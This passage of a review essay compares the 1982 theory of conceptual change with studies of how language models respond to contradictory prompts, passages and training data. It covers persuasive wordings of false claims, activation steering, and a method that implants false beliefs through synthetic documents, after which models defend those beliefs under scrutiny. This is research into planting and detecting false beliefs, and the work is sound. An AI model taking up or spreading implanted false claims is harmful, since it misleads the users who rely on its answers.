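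In the 1982 theory, plausibility depends on the individual's conceptual ecology, so nineteenth-century physicists and geologists could reasonably disagree about the age of the Earth. Sun and colleagues make a bigger departure from the theory here. They use the tested model's knowledge to decide which passage contradicts it, but not to decide how plausible the contradiction is. They treat every answer in the original collections as highly plausible and use GPT-4o to write the implausible ones, so a passage gets the same plausibility label whichever model is tested.

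As a check, a language model rates each rewritten passage from 1 to 5 for how likely what it describes is to happen. This measures probability, which Lombardi and colleagues carefully distinguished from plausibility. A method closer to the original theory would be to have the tested model rate every alternative before it reads any passage, then see whether those ratings predict which passages change its answer.

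The two kinds of contradiction also differ in ways unrelated to plausibility. The plausible passages come from the original collections, while GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones under instructions to remove any explanation. Since explanations strongly affected the open models, the missing explanations may account for some of the difference on the memory task. Even if plausibility is responsible, almost any theory would predict the result for a case as extreme as a witch's dance party. A Bayesian reasoner would also discount the passage, because a source that reports dancing aliens is probably unreliable. Evidence for the 1982 theory in particular would have to come from subtler comparisons, such as between two sensible explanations of which only one fits a model's other beliefs.

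It is also unclear whether the tasks measure acceptance. If a teacher gives a pupil a page about the tilt of the Earth's axis, then tells the pupil to ignore it and say what they think causes summer, the answer "the tilt" could mean that the page persuaded the pupil or that the pupil misunderstood the instruction. The memory task is ambiguous in the same way. It counts a switch to the passage's answer as an error, but a model that had accepted the passage's claim would also switch, and under the 1982 theory that might be a reasonable response to a plausible idea.

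Sun and colleagues varied the instructions to rule out weak wording as the problem. Even with the strongest wording, Mistral-7B gave its original answer only 23 per cent of the time after a plausible contradiction, compared with 55 per cent after agreeing text. This shows that instructions don't remove the passage's strong influence. To find out whether the model accepts the new claim or is only influenced by it, a researcher would need to leave out the instruction about which source to trust, then check whether the model uses the claim in related reasoning or merely attributes it to the passage.

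### Why earlier studies seemed to disagree

Earlier researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions about how often models keep their own answers when the prompt contradicts them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, changed the name that answered the question in each passage, so that, for example, the United States declared war on Taiwan rather than Germany in 1917. T5 models, an early family from Google, kept the answer they had memorised up to 20 per cent of the time after training on one set of questions and up to 75 per cent after training on another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names made the text incoherent, since a passage that calls London the American capital may still mention the Washington Monument. They had ChatGPT write coherent false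 passages and tested eight models. GPT-4 kept its own answer about 9 per cent of the time when given only contradicting passages, but more than 60 per cent of the time when given one supporting and one contradicting passage. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used genuine documents to correct answers that models had got wrong. Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models kept the wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 per cent of cases, and were more likely to do so if the document also mentioned that answer.

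Sun and colleagues argue that differences between tasks explain such inconsistencies. But all three of these studies asked models to answer questions from a passage, so the task can't explain why their results differ. Better explanations are the quality of the text and whether the passage gives any support to the model's answer. It may also matter whether the model was right to begin with. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) points out that most earlier studies had contradicted only correct memories. A model that keeps a wrong answer after reading a good document has failed to learn, but it is right to reject a false claim, such as one about a war with Taiwan.

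### The wording of a claim

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a false alternative, and expressed every false claim in 19 ways. Some versions cite an authority, some hedge, some take the claim for granted, and others use the tone of a poem or a social media post. They ran 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, and analysed the 16 with enough knowledge of the facts.

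After each false claim, a model answered two yes-or-no questions. If the claim was that London is the capital of France, the questions were whether London is the capital and whether Paris is. A model counted as following the prompt only if it answered yes for London and no for Paris, so that a general preference for "yes" or "no" would not affect the result.

Averaged over the models, six kinds of wording were reliably more persuasive than chance would predict: talking as if to a child, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Counterfactuals, reports of what someone else believes, hedged claims and questions were reliably less persuasive. The statistical test compares rankings, so it shows which wordings work better but not by how much.

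Some of these results resemble the research on people, whose plausibility ratings also depended on the source and on how certain a claim seemed. The models gave more weight to a claim from an authority than to one from somebody's brother, and less to a claim containing "might". The success of the childish tone is harder to explain this way, because "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" offers no evidence and no credible source. The claim is equally false in every version, so a theory based only on how well a claim fits existing knowledge can't explain any of these differences.

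A model that follows its prompt doesn't always believe it. If someone says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, "yes" is a sensible answer within the supposition. Suppositions may have ranked highly only because the models answered this way.

Larger models in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families were less likely to accept the false claims, but size made little difference in most of the Qwen3 results. Longpre and colleagues had also found that larger T5 models kept their memorised answers more often. Du and colleagues suggest that a larger model has stronger prior knowledge because it has more room to store facts, but they did not test this. Models with additional training to follow instructions were generally less likely to accept the false claims than those without it, although Qwen3-8B was a clear exception.

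### Contradictions between passages

A search engine may also supply a model with several passages that disagree. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 such cases and divided them into six types. In three types, one answer is correct, and the passages contain a faulty step of reasoning, false evidence against a scientific claim, or statements that were true at different times. In the other three, the model has to write a balanced summary of passages that express different opinions, describe the same thing at different levels of detail, or discuss different people who share a name.

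Yang and colleagues tested seven models, including leading commercial ones from 2025. These are the percentages of correct answers for those three and for the smallest model:

| Model | Faulty reasoning | False evidence | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 |

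No model reached 50 per cent on faulty reasoning. These scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the contradiction, because some of the questions, such as those based on real medical cases, would be hard without it.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how much each passage contributed to a summary. They measured how much adding the passage to the prompt of a small separate model raised the probability that model assigned to the summary, averaged over all combinations of the other passages. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised passages about people with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69 per cent of the total contribution, out of about three passages on average. The first passage also contributed the most in the other six models, and shuffling the passages did not remove the effect.

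This preference for the first passage may depend on the model and the task. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage, but Google's PaLM 2 and the smaller Llama 2 model favoured the later one. PaLM 2 kept its memorised answer 39 per cent of the time when the passage supporting it came first, and 72 per cent when that passage came last. Whichever passage a model favours, the order affects its answer without changing the evidence, which no theory of plausibility would justify.

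Yang and colleagues also trained simple probes to tell, from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, whether a prompt contained conflicting or consistent passages. For most types of conflict, the probes scored a conflicting prompt as more likely to contain a conflict than a consistent one more than 85 per cent of the time, at least in the middle and later layers. Yang and colleagues describe this as a latent awareness of conflict.

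Noticing a contradiction is also the first requirement for dissatisfaction in the 1982 theory, and William never met it. The probe results suggest that Llama-3.1-8B often has the relevant information but still writes a one-sided summary. However, a probe may be detecting some other difference between the two sets of prompts, as Herrmann and Levinstein found with probes for truth. Even a reliable signal of conflict would not be an anomaly in the 1982 sense, because there is no evidence that the model expected to reconcile the passages and failed.

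### Reasoning from a premise that contradicts memory

Repeating a claim from the prompt is easier than working out what follows from it. To say where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy, a model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but still use its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested this combination in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and Llama-3.1-8B an assumption, then asked yes-or-no questions about whether one event would cause another.

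GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right at least 90 per cent of the time when the assumption in the prompt agreed with their existing knowledge. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60 and 75 per cent. When it contradicted their knowledge, accuracy was close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. In one such example, the model must assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand and decide whether heavy rain leads to more cactus growth. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

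These results seem to conflict with Du and colleagues' experiment, in which models readily accepted suppositions. The two experiments used different models, but their questions also differ in difficulty. Agreeing that London is the capital of France after someone says "suppose" takes one step, while the question about cactuses takes at least two. The cactus question also requires the model to use a claim in further reasoning, which is one of the signs of belief, so a model can pass the easier test and fail this one.

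The wording of the prompt may explain some of the failures. The prompt asks whether one event "logically" causes another and invites the model to go beyond the given context, so a model might reasonably answer about the real world, where heavy rain isn't good for cactuses. Yamin and colleagues also suspect that companies train their models to stick to the facts, which would make reasoning from false assumptions harder.

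To rule out that influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a network of invented facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with false premises. These models made the opposite mistake. They learned to repeat the name in the premise and never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. When the researchers instead mixed the same kind of questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100 per cent. The small models could therefore learn when a premise matters, but fine-tuning did not teach them this well.

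### A direction inside the model

A prompt can change which source a model follows, and so can an intervention on the model's internal numbers. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, worked with four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They ran each model on many questions, first alone and then after a passage that contradicted the model's answer. At one layer, they averaged the list of numbers for the last token under each condition and subtracted one average from the other:

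v = average(question alone) − average(question after a contradicting passage).

When the model later reads a new passage and question, they change its numbers h at the same layer to

h′ = h + α · v.

A positive α pushes the model towards its memory, a negative one pushes it towards the passage, and zero leaves it alone.

On the main set of questions, this raised the share of answers from memory from 34 to 57 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33 to 81 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Pushing in the opposite direction raised the share of answers from the passage from 49 to 56 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 37 to 56 per cent in Qwen3-8B. As a control, Lou and colleagues built directions from random splits of the data, and these had almost no effect.

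A direction learned from one set of questions often worked on others, though unevenly. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of answers given from memory from 16 to 84 per cent on one new set, but only from 36 to 39 per cent on another. It also raised that model's score from 62 to 82 per cent on a task that required using documents containing deliberately false information. The gains in following written rules were much smaller. Pushing the model towards memory also reduced its accuracy on questions with no conflict that it normally always got right, to between 81 and 98 per cent, depending on the set.

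Lou and colleagues argue that the direction captures a choice between rival sources and not just sensitivity to the prompt. Their comparisons only partly support this. They built other directions using passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant to the question. On one set, the original direction raised the share of answers given from memory from 16 to 87 per cent, while the direction built from irrelevant passages raised it to 74. Most of the effect on that set seems to come from having any text before the question. The contradiction adds to the effect, but less than the name "knowledge selection direction" implies.

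Yang and colleagues used a similar method on contradictions between passages. They recorded a model's internal numbers as it read each passage separately, averaged them across the passages, and pushed the numbers for the combined prompt towards that average. On questions about changes over time, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 20 to 39 per cent, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B's rose only from 63 to 64 per cent.

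These interventions matter to theories of conceptual change because they alter a model's answer without making the new claim any more plausible. The same intervention works on many unrelated claims, as though someone had made a pupil more willing to agree with textbooks in general. Plausibility may still play a part when nobody intervenes, and Lou and colleagues warn that a useful way to control a model need not fully explain how the model chooses an answer. Researchers could test whether plausibility matters by measuring where a model's activations fall along the direction after it processes plausible and implausible contradictions, without any intervention. If plausible contradictions consistently moved the activations further towards the end associated with following the passage, plausibility and general trust in the prompt would be affecting the answer through the same mechanism.

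## Experiments that train a language model on contradictory claims

Training a language model on a contradictory claim changes its weights, whereas putting the same claim in a prompt affects only that conversation. Three studies from 2025 reported results that seem to conflict. In one, models adopted false claims and defended them when challenged. In the other two, training on surprising or contradictory text also disrupted unrelated knowledge.

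### Why new learning can damage old knowledge

A neural network stores everything it learns in the same set of weights, so storing a new fact can damage old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain how the brain avoids this. According to their theory, the hippocampus records individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex holds general knowledge and changes slowly as the hippocampus replays new experiences mixed with older ones.

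McClelland and his colleagues illustrated the theory with a small network that had learned about several birds and fish. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it only on the penguin, it learned quickly but began to get other animals wrong. When they mixed the penguin with the familiar animals, it learned more slowly but retained what it had learned before.

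This version of the theory had trouble explaining why people and animals sometimes learn new information very quickly. In 2020, McClelland, McNaughton and Andrew Lampinen used simple networks to show that the speed depends on how well the information fits what the network already knows. A network can quickly learn information that follows distinctions it already makes, without replay. It needs slow, mixed training only for the part that requires a new distinction. So a network that already knows some songbirds should learn another songbird more easily than a penguin.

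An ordinary language model has no second system to replay old material. The theory therefore predicts that the model will quickly learn claims that fit its existing knowledge. Claims that don't fit should take longer to learn and do more damage to that knowledge, unless the training data also include old material.

### Implanting a false claim

Slocum and colleagues set out to measure how deeply a model can come to believe something false. They chose 24 false claims and sorted them into four grades, from the most plausible to the least:

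| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing, because the model's training data end earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of recent events |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
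| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

If gravity followed an inverse cube law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth, instead of a quarter as it really does. Stating the law alone leaves many questions open, such as whether the Earth's year would have a different length. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues therefore prepared several paragraphs about a world in which it is true, with background, supporting reasons and some of the consequences.

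A language model then turned these paragraphs into documents. It listed document types, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and generated ideas for each type before writing and revising the documents. They averaged about 500 tokens each, and a full set for one claim cost roughly $80.

Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a tag at the start of each synthetic document to set it apart. Without the tag and the web pages, the model too often brought up the new claim when answering unrelated questions.

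The researchers compared this method, synthetic document finetuning, with two others. In the first, they used the most effective of 20 prompts that Claude wrote to persuade the model of the claim. The second, AlphaEdit, directly alters the weights that link a subject to a fact about it, such as those linking baking a cake to 350°F.

### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They assess it by generality, robustness and internal representation.

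Generality means that the model uses the claim in related tasks. One false claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test its generality, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer was more consistent with the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

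Prompting and synthetic documents did well on these tests, though the egregious claims had less effect on practical tasks. AlphaEdit did badly. Some effects extended to topics only distantly related to the original claim. For instance, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The scores for the most plausible grade of false claims are hard to interpret. For that grade, the researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false claim was that the event had not happened. The model often gave the false answer before any extra training because it was the likelier guess.

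A claim is robust if the model maintains it under scrutiny. To test this, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models given only a persuasive prompt often abandoned the claim. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly maintained it, and often used details from the documents to try to persuade the second model.

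Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the false claims either. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one response, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

To test whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the claims, Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been trained on a claim to pretend it was true. This model gave convincing answers to direct questions but did poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The trained models withstood the same scrutiny, though they held egregious claims less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law, for example, used it in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text, much as students' answers about force depended on the situation.

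For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe on true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or training on synthetic documents, the probe tended to classify the false claim as true and the original fact as false, again except for the most egregious claims. Since the prompted models passed this test but abandoned the false claims under pressure, this kind of probe result is weak evidence of belief on its own.

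A stricter version used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

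A claim that a probe can detect is not necessarily one the model disbelieves. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of this wording.

### What makes a claim take hold

The experiments with contradictory prompts labelled passages as plausible or implausible without measuring how plausible they were to the model. Slocum and colleagues measured this in two ways before training. They had the model rate each of the 24 claims from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), and they recorded how much probability it gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. The ratings only weakly predicted how well training worked, but the probabilities accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

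This is some of the best evidence that a claim's fit with what a model already knows affects whether the model adopts it, as Posner and colleagues said of people. But probability was a better predictor than the plausibility ratings, and Lombardi and colleagues distinguish probability from plausibility. Models may also be poor at rating plausibility numerically. If so, the ratings would be a poor measure of plausibility, and their weaker predictions would be little evidence against the concept itself.

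The grades also mix plausibility with entrenchment. Far more depends on the law of gravity than on where a golfer played in 2022. Testing improbable claims with few consequences, such as that a particular small town painted its fire station purple, would help separate the two. If models adopted such claims easily, entrenchment would better explain why the claim about gravity is so fragile.

In people, plausibility also depends on the source, but the training experiments showed hardly any such effect. Replacing invented experts and institutions in the documents with well-known ones made no clear difference, and neither did removing the experts and institutions altogether. Using everyday instead of technical language somewhat lowered belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic. How consistent the documents were with one another and how directly they stated the claim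 mattered much more.

The number of documents also mattered. Models generally began to give false answers after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and further documents made false answers about egregious claims more common. For these claims, repeating documents was less effective than adding new ones. A model trained on 40,000 different documents gave the answer that fitted one egregious claim 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a model trained on 2,000 documents, repeated to keep the total amount of training the same.

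After training only on paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did after training on many kinds of document, but it used the claim much less in related reasoning. Testing only whether the model could state the claim would have missed this difference.

### Surprising words that turn up in the wrong places

A model that has adopted a claim should use it only where it is relevant. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) examined how training on a single text affects the rest of a model's knowledge. This Google DeepMind study is separate from the one by Sun, Bai and Dredze on contradictory prompts.

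The researchers had Google's Gemini model generate 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from plain facts, through fantasy and falsehood, to scrambled words. One strange text about hurricanes stated that people associate joy with the colour vermilion.

The researchers trained the model on batches of eight examples, and for at least 20 batches in a row they replaced one example in each with the chosen text. They did this separately for each text, then gave the model the beginnings of other sentences on the same theme. After training on the text about joy, the model became more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

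They call this effect priming. For a keyword k, the priming score is

S_prime = the average of P_after(k | T) / P_before(k | T) over all test sentences T,

where P_before and P_after are the probabilities that the model gives the keyword before and after learning the text. If the probability of "vermilion" in the sentence about sand rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, that sentence contributes a ratio of 100. A separate memorisation score applies the same ratio to the text that the model learned.

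The researchers tested eight properties of a text as predictors of priming. The best was the probability that the model gave the keyword in that text before training. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and caused little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma models and in Meta's Llama. It was already present after a model had seen a text just three times, with 20 batches between showings.

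Some texts prime "vermilion" more than others, and the difference must come from the texts themselves, because all 110 use the same test sentences and start from the same probabilities. A ratio can exaggerate changes in rare words, since a tiny increase in a tiny probability may still be a hundredfold one, but this can't explain the main result because the word is equally rare for every text.

However, a word can be improbable without contradicting anything. For example, one of the texts, a deliberately boring story, mentions that an artist came from Tajikistan, a word hardly anyone would guess. Most of the evidence in this study therefore concerns surprise rather than contradiction.

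An earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), found that models retained facts that conflicted with common knowledge through tens of thousands of further training steps. These facts lasted longer and caused more priming than mundane or jumbled versions of the same facts. The results are compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that egregious claims are the hardest to implant, because a model can reproduce a strange sentence for a long time without relying on it when it reasons.

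Sun, Aksitov and colleagues compare priming with the way surprise triggers the storage of new memories in the hippocampus. The comparison is loose because a language model that learns through its weights has nothing to protect its general knowledge from surprising information. In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus provides this protection by holding such information separately.

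### Rewriting a text in smaller steps

If a keyword's low probability causes priming, making the keyword easier to predict should reduce the priming. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues tested this on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, four for each keyword. They had each text rewritten to lead up to the keyword gradually, a method they call "stepping stones".

One example is the claim that ripe bananas are mainly vermilion. The stepping-stone version first describes them as bright red-orange instead of the usual yellow, then gives vermilion as the more accurate name for the colour, so the word is less surprising when it appears.

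With these rewrites, the median text caused 75 per cent less priming in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent less in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original text. Two other methods, rewording the text and spelling out its consequences, reduced priming less. These results make it more likely that surprise is a cause of priming and that the correlation is not an accident of how the texts were chosen.

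However, the score only counts the keyword. The new version of the banana text contains another surprising phrase, "red-orange", which the model may now apply to sand. The researchers describe the method as dividing the surprise among several words, and suggest that future measures include synonyms. Without such a measure, it is unclear how much of the priming disappears and how much moves to a related word.

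Stepping stones resemble the bridging analogies that take students from a spring to a table through intermediate cases. But bridging analogies help a student accept a claim, whereas stepping stones limit where a model applies a word. Bridging analogies also start from something the student already has right, while the intermediate claim that a banana is red-orange is as false as the claim that it is vermilion. A closer parallel would be a set of documents that led from accepted physics to the inverse cube law in small steps. Researchers could then test whether a model trained on them still identified the law as an error.

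The researchers also found a way to reduce priming without changing the text. They trained the model as usual, then cancelled the largest 8 per cent of the changes to its weights. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96 per cent and left memorisation largely intact. They do not know why this works, or why surprising words cause priming. It may be that a surprising text requires bigger changes to the weights to memorise. Priming rose along with memorisation during training in PaLM 2, which fits this explanation, but it did not in Gemma or Llama.

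### Facts that contradict earlier training

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes surprise from contradiction by comparing contradictory facts with facts that were merely new. The experiments used two sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Each fact was a single sentence, such as one saying that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is French. The new facts used invented names in the same kind of sentence, such as one saying that Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan.

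The researchers first tested whether a simple program could tell familiar, new and contradictory sentences apart. The program received summaries of the model's internal activity and of its gradients, which indicate how training on the sentence would change the model's weights. It classified 94.7 per cent of the sentences correctly with the smallest GPT-2 as released, and 99.5 per cent after the researchers had trained the model on the familiar facts. Guessing would give about 33 per cent. A program that used only the model's output probabilities scored about 98 per cent in both cases.

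These sentences make the task fairly easy because the new ones contain unfamiliar names and the contradictory ones give familiar people improbable attributes. A program could do well by checking how familiar the name is and how likely the ending is. Such a program would be useful for filtering simple training data, but it could miss contradictions that take a few steps of reasoning, such as the one between the distance theory of the seasons and the fact that Sydney has winter in July.

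The main experiment measured damage to unrelated knowledge. Clemente and colleagues taught 2,000 facts to the smallest GPT-2 model, then another 1,000 new ones. Afterwards, it still got about 93 per cent of the first 2,000 right. They then took a model that had learned both sets and taught it 1,000 facts that contradicted the second set. Its accuracy on the first set fell to 18 per cent, although the contradictory facts had nothing to do with that set.

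The researchers repeated the contradictory training with fewer facts. They also tried ROME and MEMIT, two methods that edit selected weights directly:

| Method | Contradictory facts | Unrelated facts still correct | Contradictory facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights | 10 | 11% | 100% |
| Training all weights | 100 | 24% | 100% |
| Training all weights | 1,000 | 18% | 99% |
| ROME | 10 | 89% | 24% |
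| ROME | 1,000 | 15% | 16% |
| MEMIT | 10 | 96% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 61% | 20% |

MEMIT preserved more old knowledge than the other methods, but mainly because the model learned very little. Even when all its weights were trained, the model gave the new answer to only 43 to 58 per cent of reworded questions, so it had often memorised a sentence without learning the fact in a more general form.

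Clemente and colleagues also tried to protect old knowledge by changing only the parts of the network that earlier training had used least. This kept accuracy on the old facts above 98 per cent when the new facts did not contradict them, but accuracy was around 22 per cent when they trained the model on 1,000 contradictory facts and changed 8,000 units of the network. Larger models showed the same contrast.

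The table also shows that ten contradictory facts did at least as much harm as 1,000 when the researchers trained all the weights. If contradiction itself causes the damage, more contradictions should do more harm. Perhaps training a model repeatedly on ten sentences makes it favour their endings regardless of content. The researchers tested new facts that contradicted nothing only in batches of 1,000, so we can't tell how much harm ten of those would have done.

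Contradictory facts also took about twice as many passes through the data to learn as new ones. This fits the prediction that information takes longer to learn when it conflicts with existing knowledge, but it makes the comparison less even, because the extra training could itself have erased more old knowledge. In other runs, Clemente and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and kept the settings the same for both kinds of fact. The models learned the contradictory facts poorly and still lost far more old knowledge than when they learned new facts, so extra training can't fully explain the difference.

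New facts can damage what a model has stored even when they don't contradict it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people and found that further training on new people quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the others. Facts about a stranger neither contradict what a model knows nor follow from it. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, a network would have to learn many such facts slowly, with old material mixed in. Clemente and colleagues' new facts were equally arbitrary but did little harm, so the amount of damage must also depend on how the model is trained.

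### Why stable beliefs and damage are compatible

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Slocum and colleagues' three tests are all about the implanted claim, so a model could pass them even if it had forgotten what language Danielle Darrieux spoke. Slocum and colleagues also looked for a kind of spillover similar to priming, and found that their models mentioned the implanted subject in distantly related answers somewhat more often than the original model did, even with the web pages and the tag.

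The training data also differed greatly. GPT-2 learned from isolated sentences that gave no reason why the earlier fact had been wrong. The documents about gravity or cakes gave reasons for the claim, described its consequences, and presented it in many ways. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, this background could help by making more of the new information fit with what the model already knows. The web pages may also help because they resemble the old material that the brain replays, although the researchers added them for another reason. Clemente and colleagues, by contrast, trained on the contradictory facts without repeating any of the old ones.

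However, mixing in ordinary text doesn't prevent every kind of spillover. In the main experiments by Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, seven of the eight examples in each batch were ordinary training data, but surprising texts still caused priming.

Size is another possible explanation, because a model with 70 billion weights may have more room to store a new claim without disturbing old ones. But the damage persisted in GPT-J, which is much larger than the smallest GPT-2. Damage is also harder to find in larger models. As Clemente and colleagues point out, the 2,000 facts they tracked were a much smaller share of the knowledge stored in those models, so other knowledge could have been damaged without their noticing. The number of new claims isn't a sufficient explanation either, since just ten seriously damaged existing knowledge in the smallest model.

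None of the three studies varies these factors one at a time. The most useful next experiment would test the model on a few thousand unrelated facts before and after implanting a claim with synthetic documents. If the theory is right, egregious claims should damage the model's knowledge of those facts the most, especially when the training leaves out the web pages.

### Two answers stored in one model

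Training can also leave a model with two incompatible answers. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied this conflict in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. They invented 2,000 people and trained each model on their short biographies. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as where the person went to university. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of each model on only one biography per person.

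The researchers used the logit lens, a technique that shows what a model would predict if its calculation stopped at a given layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew more confident in an answer through the middle layers. From about layer 40, the copy trained without contradictions became still more confident, while the copy trained on contradictions became less certain as probability shifted to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern.

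Pham and colleagues then tried to resolve the conflict by intervening in the model's internal computation. While the conflicted model processed a question, they replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, with the output of the same layer in the comparison copy. At the most effective layer, this changed the model's answer to the comparison copy's in 21 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59 to 67 per cent in the other models.

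Pham and colleagues repeated the test with facts about real subjects and managed to switch only 14 to 43 per cent of the answers. These conflicts were partly artificial too, because the researchers created them by replacing a fact with a false alternative. The models may also have learned something about these subjects in their original training, which would make the conflict harder to control. The researchers found no single mechanism that handles conflicts in general, and suggest that separate parts of the network may store the competing facts.

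People also seem to keep an old idea alongside the one that should have replaced it, which is why they hesitate over statements like "The Earth revolves around the sun". In both people and models, two answers appear to compete before one is chosen. But people usually form the intuitive idea years before they learn the scientific one, whereas the models learned both biographies in the same round of training.

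The experiments by Slocum and colleagues are a better match in this respect, because the models had already learned the truth before they were trained on false claims. The model that mentioned 350°F before choosing 450°F could still produce the old answer, and the model trained on the inverse cube law could still recognise it as wrong. But the idea that survives in these models is the correct one from their original training, whereas a person who hesitates over a statement about the Earth and the Sun has kept a mistaken idea, which everyday experience may help to preserve.

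## Tests of language models over many steps, and memory systems built on Piaget's terms

In a long conversation, a language model receives information piece by piece, and a later message may correct an earlier one. With each new message, the model can keep or change its answer. Researchers have tested this with puzzles that have a definite answer at every step, and with long debates and readings about questions without one.

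### The essay and the library

In 1989, the psychologist Ruth Byrne studied a reasoning problem called the suppression task. In one version, people read that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she does have an essay to finish. They readily conclude that she will study late. If they then read a third premise, that she will study late in the library if it stays open, most say that she may or may not study late. But if the third premise is that she will study late if she has some textbooks to read, most keep their original conclusion. Her plan depends on the library being open, whereas having textbooks to read is just another reason to go.

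*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) turned this task into Belief-R, a test for language models. It has 1,074 problems in which the third premise should change the answer and 670 in which it shouldn't. A language model wrote the premises, and the researchers kept only the problems on which at least four out of five people agreed.

They tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are now long out of date. Most of the smaller models that could handle the first two premises almost never revised their conclusion. The larger ones sometimes did, but those that correctly revised more often also tended to revise more often when they shouldn't have. The best models' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of problem, was about 50 per cent. A model that always ignored the third premise would score the same, because it would get every problem of one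 kind right and every problem of the other kind wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

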